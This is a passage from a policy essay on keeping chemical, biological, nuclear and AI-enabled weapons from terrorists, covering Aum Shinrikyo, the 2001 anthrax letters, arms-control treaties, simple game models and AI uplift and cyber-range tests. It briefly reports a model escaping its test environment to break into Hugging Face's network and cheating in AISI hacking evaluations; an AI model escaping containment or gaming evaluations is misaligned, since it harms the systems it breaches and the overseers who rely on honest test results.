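Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept their conclusion but think it addresses the wrong risk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft a much likelier route to nuclear terrorism than a deliberate gift, since the world has well over a million kilograms of highly enriched uranium and some of it is poorly guarded. Leah points out that the material might come from an individual, like the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology abroad. Press agreed in an online discussion that a rogue commander might get a bomb if a government collapsed,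 but said that he and Lieber had not studied that danger.

If both sides are right, most of the danger comes from carelessness, corruption and state collapse. This would be encouraging for an agreement to keep these weapons from terrorists, because a government gains nothing when thieves rob its stores and might accept a rival's help in guarding them.

### Tracing a germ attack

Lieber and Press wrote about nuclear weapons, and their argument is weaker for biological ones because a disease outbreak, unlike a nuclear explosion, may not look like an attack. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) includes the case among past attempts at biological terrorism. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the attack came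 to light about a year later, after the cult's leader publicly accused his aides.

The list of suspects is also much longer after a biological attack than after a nuclear one. A terrorist group cannot make its own enriched uranium, so a nuclear bomb must at some point have come from a state, whereas dangerous germs exist in nature, in hospitals and in many laboratories.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how hard it can be to find the attacker, even for a powerful country investigating an attack on its own soil. The letters, which went to news organisations and two senators, caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. According to CIDRAP's *NRC* (2011), the FBI took seven years to conclude that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's own infectious disease institute. He killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges. Before the FBI reached its conclusion,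 some American news reports had wrongly linked the anthrax to Iraq.

Some doubt remains about the source of the spores. The FBI traced them to a flask at Ivins's institute. A committee of scientists who reviewed the work found genetic similarities consistent with this account, but said the FBI had not fully explored other explanations. The title of the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) states their conclusion. The FBI replied, in the US Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review*, that its case had always depended on the whole investigation, not only the science.

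Press made a similar point about nuclear attacks. He thought American officials worried too much about laboratory forensics, because intercepted messages, informers and tips from allies usually identify the culprits. He noted that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al Qaeda well before the group claimed them. This part of the argument applies fairly well to biological attacks, since a government that gave a pathogen to a terrorist group would still have to communicate with the group and trust it to keep quiet.

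Forensics may also improve. Genetic engineers can get the same result in many ways, and their habitual choices leave patterns in the DNA. In 2018 a machine-learning system matched engineered DNA to the right laboratory 48 per cent of the time, and by 2020 another had reached 70 per cent, choosing among more than 1,000 laboratories. The best entry in a 2021 contest reached 81.9 per cent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025). A related system identified the right country more than 75 per cent of the time.

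These tests were easier than a real case would be. They used plasmids, small loops of DNA, that researchers had published openly. Scientists have far fewer engineered pathogens to learn from, and secret weapons laboratories do not publish their work. An attacker could also imitate another laboratory's habits, use methods that leave no trace, or release a natural germ. Lewis and colleagues warn that a false match could be catastrophic if it led one state to blame another for an attack.

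Even strong evidence has to convince other governments. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but he has no standing team. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* explains that he draws on a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by member states, and that the system depends on voluntary contributions.

So a government that sponsored a germ attack could have a better chance of going undetected than one that sponsored a nuclear attack. But an epidemic of a contagious disease could easily reach the country that sponsored it, so every government has a reason not to start one, even if it would never be caught. Anthrax and nerve gas poisoning do not normally pass between people, so a sponsor could more safely use these weapons against a rival. Rivals' shared interest in keeping weapons from terrorists is therefore probably strongest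 for engineered plagues, and weaker for the weapons that terrorists have actually used.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo did more than any other group to make governments take this danger seriously. It was a Japanese religious cult that grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that an apocalypse was coming and that his followers should hasten it. The cult turned towards mass killing after its candidates lost badly in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections.

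Few terrorist groups have had Aum's resources. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts the cult's assets at more than $1 billion and its membership at 40,000 to 60,000, with about three times as many members in Russia as in Japan. Asahara recruited scientists from leading Japanese universities. The cult owned about two dozen properties in Japan and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union.

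Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first and failed. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody fell ill. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Several members accidentally exposed themselves to the cult's biological products and were unharmed. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. He adds that it would probably have failed anyway, because its methods of growing and spreading germs were crude and its scientists lacked practical experience with bacteria. Asahara, the cult's leader, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to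 make groups like his waste their time.

The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 it released the gas in a residential area of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official toll as 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that another victim died in 2020 after years of severe illness, and that the cult's attacks killed 27 people in all.

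Neither Japan nor its allies saw the subway attack coming. A lawyer for the victims blames a botched police investigation that failed to connect Aum, the cult responsible, to its earlier crimes. An American law enforcement official told the Senate investigators that Aum had not been "on our radar screen", although the cult had been buying sensitive technology in the United States.

Aum was the kind of enemy that all governments share. It planned to attack both the Japanese and American governments, and it recruited and shopped for weapons in Russia. But it spent years and millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons, and a bomb on the subway trains it attacked with sarin might have killed more people. Afterwards, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within a decade, which has not happened in the three decades since.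 Governments may therefore have less to fear from existing weapons than they claim, and much of the argument for denying AI to terrorists depends on whether AI would supply the expertise that Aum lacked.

### Restraint and denial as games

Two simple games with invented numbers show why a shared enemy makes agreement easier. In the restraint game, states A and B each decide whether to build a weapon. The first number in each cell is A's result, the second is B's, and higher is better.

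| | B abstains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by arming whatever B does, because arming gets it 4 instead of 3 if B abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if B arms. The same is true of B, so both arm and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had abstained.

Now suppose that arming alone is worth only 2. If B abstains, A prefers to abstain too, since 3 is more than 2, but if B arms, A still prefers to arm. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are now both stable, because neither state would gain by changing course alone. A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to abstain. If A thinks B will abstain with probability *p*, abstaining is worth 3*p* on average and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Abstaining is better only when *p* is greater than one half.

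Inspections can reduce what a state gains by arming while its rival abstains, because a rival that discovers the cheating early can respond before the cheater has much of an advantage. The gain is also small if the weapon is not very useful. Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons did not require trust, because his staff saw so little use for them that abstaining was the better choice whether or not rivals did the same.

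In the denial game, both states have something that terrorists want, and each decides whether to secure it. A leak from either state leads to an attack in which each state loses 100. An unsecured state has a 10 per cent chance of a leak. A state can remove that chance by securing what it has, at a loss of 4. The table gives each state's expected loss, so this time lower numbers are better.

| | B secures | B does not |
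|---|---|---|
| **A secures** | 4, 4 | 14, 10 |
| **A does not** | 10, 14 | 19, 19 |

If only A secures, it gives up 4 and still faces an expected loss of 10 from B's weak security. If neither does, each faces an expected loss of 19 rather than 20, because there is a 1 per cent chance that both leak, and the model counts the damage only once in that case.

Each state does better by securing its own materials, whatever its rival does. If B secures its materials, A loses 4 by doing the same and 10 by not doing so. If B does not, A loses 14 if it secures its own and 19 if it doesn't. Neither state has to trust the other or inspect its laboratories. A state that has already secured its own materials would accept up to 10 in further losses to secure its rival's, since that would cut its original loss from 14 to 4.

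This result depends on security being cheap. Suppose it costs 12. If both states secure their materials, each loses 12. If only one does, it loses 22 and the other loses 10. If neither does, each loses 19. Each state now does better by leaving its materials unsecured, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer losing 12 to losing 19. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises at any cost between 10 and 19. Above 19, joint security costs each state more than the loss it prevents.

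Aid can still help if securing materials costs 12. Once A has secured its materials, B would save 10 by securing its own, so A would need to contribute only a little more than 2 to change B's mind. A would gain 10 from B securing its materials.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that a leak hurts both states equally, but terrorists often have a preferred enemy. If B would lose only 30 in an attack, securing would reduce its expected loss by 3, less than the 4 it costs. A would then have to pay part of B's security costs. In the extreme case, B might welcome the attack, which is again the problem of state sponsorship.

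The problem is harder with more than two states. If nine other countries are unsecured, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 61 per cent. A tenth country that secured its own materials would reduce its expected loss by only 3.9, slightly less than the cost of 4, so it might reasonably decide not to. This result depends on counting the damage only once, when in reality a second attack would do further harm. The example still illustrates why governments want nearly every country to join a denial agreement.

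Governments also do not know the real chance of a leak. A government that estimated it at 3 per cent would not spend 4 to prevent it. A government may also hesitate to accept help if foreign advisers would see its military secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off for inspections. Security can also require a country to give up useful research or trade, and for AI this loss could be very large.

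### Was terrorism a motive at the time?

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first of the two, had very little to do with terrorists. The reasons Nixon's staff gave in 1969 were mainly about military usefulness and political drawbacks. Meselson's warning about cheap weapons mostly concerned other states. Terrorism became a major diplomatic subject only after the killing of Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, five months after governments began signing the convention.

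The convention's wording also suggests that its drafters were thinking about states. Article III forbids members to transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers terrorists. But its ban on helping others make the weapons mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. This wording closely follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose main purpose was to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the nuclear treaty united powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but that better describes one of its later uses than its original purpose.

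The United States was also slow to pass the law against private weapon-making that Article IV required. Congress did not make such weapon-making a federal crime until 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989* (1990) is the record of a hearing on the bill that May. By the time the bill became law, its title included the word "Anti-Terrorism".

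The Chemical Weapons Convention uses broader language. It bars members from transferring chemical weapons "to anyone" or helping "anyone" do what the treaty forbids, and it requires them to pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies. Yet the negotiators' main worry among third parties was states such as Iraq and Libya, and a ban on helping "anyone" was useful against them too.

After the Tokyo attack, fighting terrorism became one of the arguments for American ratification, and President Clinton told Congress in February 1997 that the treaty would help. The argument does not seem to have been overwhelming. Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993, and according to Foreign Policy in Focus, a Washington research group, the Foreign Relations Committee did not recommend it until April 1996, more than a year after the attack. The full Senate took another year. The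 Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records its chairman introducing three former secretaries of defense who had come to oppose the treaty, something he believed had never happened before.

Sceptics had reason to doubt that the Chemical Weapons Convention would stop terrorists. Its routine inspections would not have found Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant, because nobody had declared it. The convention probably helped more by requiring each country to make producing such weapons a crime and to keep track of the relevant chemicals. Japan outlawed making or possessing sarin only after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway.

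The third premise of the argument from precedent is therefore mostly wrong about why rivals made the two conventions. Keeping the weapons from terrorists became an important reason for supporting the treaties after the Soviet collapse and the Tokyo attack. American counterterrorism funding also rose in this later period. The Congressional Research Service's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that the Clinton administration identified $8.6 billion for fighting terrorism in its budget for 2000, $3 billion more than the year before.

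*Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the anthrax letters increased the urgency again. The Bush administration still did not reconsider the inspection protocol it had rejected in July 2001. That November, it proposed that countries pass stricter criminal laws and tighten security around dangerous germs. It wanted to do more to keep these weapons from terrorists without accepting more verification that states were restraining themselves.

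### Securing the Soviet weapons

Cooperation to keep weapons from leaking had begun ten years earlier. In late 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, Congress approved a plan by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. It also paid for the work at the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant and at the chemical weapons site at Shchuchye. In a separate operation in 1994, the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan.

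Weapons expertise could spread as well as materials. Former Soviet weapons scientists were going months without pay, so the United States, Russia, Japan and the European Union set up a centre in Moscow to fund civilian research for them. The fear that terrorists would seek their expertise was justified, because Aum had approached former Soviet chemical and biological institutes for help. Smithson (2002), a weapons specialist, told senators that the scientists declined.

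In terms of the denial game, the United States paid to secure another state's materials because a leak would hurt the United States too. It worried about possible sales to Iran, Iraq or North Korea as well as to terrorists. Russia accepted the money when it was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington, but even then it did not let Americans into its army's main biological laboratories.

The cooperation faded as Russia grew richer and relations worsened. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013 and accepted a narrower one. At the end of 2014, after it annexed Crimea and the West responded with sanctions, Russia ended most of the joint work on nuclear security. Both countries still had good reason to fear nuclear theft. Russia may have thought it could now guard its own sites, but the decision suggests that rivals' shared interest in keeping weapons from terrorists can outlast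 the cooperation it once produced.

### Resolution 1540

The two conventions bind only their members, and many members had done little to control private groups. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to address both problems with Resolution 1540. It requires every country to refuse support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such efforts, and to protect weapons-related materials and control their export. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding duties on all states.

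The vote on the resolution was unanimous. Russia sponsored it together with the United States, Britain, France and others, and China supported it after the United States dropped a reference to intercepting shipments at sea. Many developing countries disliked seeing fifteen governments make law for everyone, a complaint similar to the one about the Australia Group. The resolution is nevertheless the best evidence that rivals can agree to deny these weapons to terrorists. It placed no limits on their own arsenals, and the five permanent members all kept their nuclear weapons.

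Its record is harder to judge. More than 180 countries have reported on their laws to a committee of the Council, and many have passed new ones. But governments describe their own progress, and the committee has no inspectors and does not punish countries that do nothing. Controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear materials. A poor country with no weapons industry may reasonably see other problems as more pressing. The rules also depend on governments controlling their territory. Islamic State made its own mustard agent in the parts of Iraq and Syria it held, and used it against Syrian rebels at Marea in 2015.

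The powers have continued to support the resolution even as relations between them have worsened. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate for ten years. They gave up little by agreeing, since the committee makes few demands, but they did keep it going, whereas the Nunn–Lugar work ended.

### Removing Syria's stockpile

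The most impressive practical cooperation was over Syria. After the Ghouta attack in August 2013, President Obama threatened to bomb Assad's forces. The American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, met in Geneva and agreed on 14 September that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan two weeks later. Its resolution also required countries to report any attempt by non-state actors to obtain the weapons.

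Several rival countries helped to move Syria's chemical stockpile through a civil war. Russia supplied armoured lorries, and the United States supplied containers and tracking equipment. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected the chemicals at the port of Latakia, and Russian and Chinese warships helped to escort them. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, then neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The operation continued after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June.

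Fear of terrorists was only one of the motives. Obama wanted to stop Assad from using gas again without starting another war, and Putin wanted to save his ally from American bombs. But both also saw jihadist groups gaining ground near the stockpile. Putin claimed that the rebels had carried out the Ghouta attack, which let him present the removal as a way of disarming them. In August 2014, two months after the last shipment, Islamic State captured the large Syrian air base at Tabqa. Assad had hidden some weapons from the inspectors, but the group had far less nerve agent within reach than it would have had a year earlier.

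## How AI-enabled weapons differ from chemical and biological ones

One worry about AI is that a chatbot could give the next Aum Shinrikyo the practical knowledge of biology that the cult lacked. But writers often use the phrase "AI-enabled superweapons" to mean something else, and it covers at least three things.

AI can help people make known weapons, for example by coaching a beginner through growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. It can attack computer networks, for example by breaking into a power company's systems without a human operator. It could also give one state a decisive military lead. If AI let that state's navy find all of a rival's nuclear submarines, for example, the rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate.

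As of December 2026, AI that attacks networks clearly exists. AI that helps with known weapons exists to some degree, but nobody is sure how much it would help a terrorist. No state is known to have an AI system that gives it a decisive lead over a nuclear-armed rival, although several want one.

### Help with making known weapons

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability that an AI system adds to what someone could do with other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind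 and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without their usual safety filters.

The researchers set both groups the same five harmless tasks, which together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. They could start some tasks only after completing an earlier one, so not everyone tried all five. Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

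The chatbot group did somewhat better on most tasks. In keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent succeeded with chatbots and 55 per cent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than written instructions do.

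So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The chatbots are also out of date. Even the newest, which became available only in the second half of the trial, are now more than a year old. The chatbots often made mistakes in the task that involved reading DNA sequences, which more recent biology software handles better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

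However, the trial left out several things a real attacker would have to do: obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the separate tasks into one project, and work out how to spread an agent, which Aum did badly.

The trial provides little evidence about people like Aum's scientists. Someone with training can notice a chatbot's mistakes and ask better questions, and Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. A wealthy group with a few biologists might therefore gain more from AI than a lone beginner.

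AI companies' own ratings are more worrying than the trial's results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for help with novel ones.

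These ratings are cautious judgements about what a model might do, so they do not contradict the trial. Claude Opus 4 was one of the chatbots used in the trial, and beginners gained little from it. But nobody has published a trial of that size with late 2026 models, so the public evidence about beginners is weakest for these models, which matter most.

### Would AI make anyone more willing to use germs?

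A group that can make a biological weapon may still not want to use it. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He accepts that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design, but thinks it doesn't change the reasons against using them or the practical difficulties of doing so.

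Aum's failures cast doubt on Lewis's claim that the weapons are "easy to make", as does a trial in which about 94 per cent of participants did not complete the core tasks. Lewis also writes that biological weapons have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car, which overlooks Japan's attacks in China and the anthrax letters of 2001.

Lewis is probably right about the major powers, though. Nixon's staff thought biological weapons were slow, unreliable and redundant beside nuclear weapons. A chatbot that explains laboratory work does not change that, and the major powers have always had enough biologists. But Lewis's argument depends on germs remaining unpredictable. If AI eventually helped a government design a germ whose effects it could control, part of the staff's case for giving up biological weapons would no longer hold.

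The same reasons have much less force for some terrorists, such as Asahara, who wanted to bring on an apocalypse. Most terrorist groups, unlike Aum, have political aims and supporters to keep, and an epidemic would probably hurt both. But one group that is both willing and able is enough for an attack. Lewis's disincentives help explain why so few groups are willing, but they will not stop those few if AI makes more of them able.

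His claim about practical difficulties is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skills, not the use of a weapon, so their trial neither supports nor refutes the claim.

If Lewis is right that governments have no use for biological weapons, the case for a denial agreement is stronger, because governments would give up very little by keeping AI help with these weapons away from terrorists.

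### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence that AI can attack networks is much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

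AISI then built harder ranges. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, and its defences were stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

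*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a cyber range used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

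The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against being used for hacking, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public, but they do indicate what a thief or a government with its own copy might have.

The security firm Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", so the best-protected targets may still be beyond GPT-6 Astra's reach.

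OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber attacks, and AISI considers its own results consistent with this. OpenAI defines a model as "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

Real intrusions have happened too. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three, though the consultancy sells cyber security and has some interest in alarming its readers. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In July 2026 a model escaped from its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations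 in another Asian country.

None of these incidents resembles a mass-casualty attack. Hackers could kill people by shutting down hospitals or electricity supplies, but controlling a company's computers is far from killing thousands. Network attacks therefore probably do not belong in the same class as nerve gas and plague. Governments worry about them, but many also use them.

### Telling military from civilian technology

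Any agreement that limits AI-enabled weapons requires governments to be able to recognise a forbidden one. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly someone can convert one into the other.

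Factories that make biological weapons are much harder to tell from civilian ones than warships are from cargo ships. Lewis recalls that some early proposals against biological weapons considered restricting breweries for this reason. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to banned weapons. Lewis treats the bombing as a mistake and describes the suspected weapons as biological, though American officials said at the time that they were chemical.

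The difficulty of telling weapons from civilian technology can change over time. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors.

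Vaynman and Volpe's other measure is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When a technology is highly integrated, an inspector checking one use may learn secrets about many others. This adds to the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both measures, and five of the ratings are especially relevant here.

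| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Range of military uses | Range of civilian uses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Yes | Narrow | Narrow | Yes, with various forms of verification |
| Nuclear | No | Narrow | Narrow | Yes, with intrusive inspection |
| Chemical | No | Narrow | Broad | Yes, with intrusive inspection |
| Biological since 1953 | No | Narrow | Broad | Yes, without verification |
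| Cyber weapons | No | Broad | Broad | None |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where detecting cheating takes more inspection than governments can safely allow. They place cyber weapons there and expect AI to fall there too. They argue that military AI will probably look much like civilian AI, and that both armies and companies will use it everywhere. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges.

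The Zero Energy test illustrates their point about conversion. AISI used a commercial model with some of its safeguards off and did not need to build a special weapon. An inspector walking through the data centre that runs such a model could not tell whether its users were writing software or breaking into a ministry's network.

AI also seems to be developing more like satellites than rockets. Early satellites did one job each, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the 1970s spacecraft could do many things, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of superpower talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The leading AI models are likewise general systems that write software, answer medical questions and find security flaws.

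Still, the prediction about AI is less certain than it sounds, because Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They excluded components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI often fits those categories better. Their measures also do not fully explain the two conventions. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have the same ratings in the table, yet only the chemical convention provides for inspectors. This is probably partly because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, while a dangerous germ can be grown from a tiny sample. We therefore also need to know whether making AI requires anything large enough for outsiders to count.

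Their argument also applies mainly to restraint, since rivals have less need to inspect each other's precautions against terrorists.

### Usefulness, inputs and copies

Biological weapons were easier to ban than chemical weapons largely because armies had less use for them. Some kinds of AI would likewise be much easier to give up than others. AI that teaches beginners to make known weapons is worth little to a government with its own laboratories and nuclear missiles. AI that attacks networks is valuable even in peacetime, for spying and sabotage. A system that gave its owner a decisive lead would be worth far more than any weapon either convention banned.

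Civilian uses also make AI-enabled weapons harder to ban than chemical ones. Governments could ban sarin weapons and leave the chemical industry running, because hardly anyone needs sarin for a peaceful purpose. In AI, the same ability is often both dangerous and valuable. For example, a model that can find vulnerabilities in a power company's network can help an attacker exploit them or help the company fix them.

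Controlling inputs is more promising for AI, which in this respect is closer to chemical weapons than to biological ones. Nerve agents require ingredients that inspectors can track, but germs do not. Developers of advanced AI need specialised chips, which governments can track and which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to fissile material. Hatz finds that several proposals for controlling AI therefore concentrate on the chip supply chain.

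A chip is more like the fermentors in the old anthrax plant at Terre Haute, which later made antibiotics, than like an ingredient. It is reusable, general-purpose equipment, and possessing it proves very little about what the owner intends to do with it. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Counting chips can therefore help governments find out who might be building a powerful new system, but it helps much less in finding out who has a copy of an old one.

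The biggest difference may be that AI models can be copied. Nobody can use a destroyed nerve gas shell, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies. AISI found in 2026 that the leading models released this way, called open-weight models, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag held, open-weight models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear by about the middle of 2027. But AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

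Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before they publish it. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not survive further training by someone else.

The owner of a closed AI model can monitor how customers use it, block some requests, and repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. A government that sold nerve gas shells could do none of this after delivery. So a closed model is in some ways easier to keep from terrorists than a chemical weapon, provided that nobody steals it.

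AI technology usually belongs to companies, whereas governments held the arsenals that the two conventions banned and could order their own armies to destroy them. Hatz notes that critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons often point to the large role of private developers in AI. Private chemical companies' support helped the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they did not have to give up their main product, whereas an AI company might have to under an agreement on AI-enabled weapons.

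Governments can exert control over AI that companies own, since companies need permits and electricity and have offices that the police can visit. AISI received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra to test before its release. But a government negotiating about AI is partly negotiating over the property of firms that its economy may depend on, and those firms will lobby it.

### Could the general purpose criterion cover AI?

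The conventions judge a germ or poison by its holder's purpose, so in one respect they already cover AI. An agent designed with AI's help is as illegal as any other if that purpose is hostile, and governments need no new treaty to ban it.

A similar rule for the AI system itself is harder to write. A treaty might forbid systems whose type and abilities no peaceful purpose can justify, which closely follows the wording on biological agents. But that wording also mentions quantities, which are often the best evidence of purpose. A laboratory may need a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would not need a tonne. Quantity is not evidence of an AI model's purpose, because a hospital and a terrorist could use identical copies.

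A general model also has no single purpose, because its users, who may number in the millions, each have their own. Its developer could honestly say that it holds the model for peaceful reasons, and so could nearly every customer. A rule based on purpose would work better for a specialised system, such as one trained only to design poisons. Even then, the owner could claim to be working on defence, as governments with secret germ laboratories have done.

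Negotiators could instead define dangerous systems by what they can do, much as the chemical convention's schedules list the substances that need the most attention. OpenAI's definition of a Critical model is a rough example. But abilities are harder to measure than toxicity. AISI has found that a model's measured ability changes with how much computing power testers let it use. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Any threshold would also need frequent revision, since the range that AISI spent five months building proved inadequate in its first test.

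Governments could use a list of dangerous abilities to decide which AI systems companies must guard most closely, but not which to ban, because the same abilities have legitimate uses. A denial agreement mostly requires deciding which systems to guard.

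## Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

A government trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists could guard the chips that train and run it, the model's weights, or the service through which the public uses the model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose guarding all three and also want an international ban on publishing the weights of certain models. Most of their proposals adapt older controls on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

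### Tracking chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with good records might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. They would also confirm the disposal of worn-out chips, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

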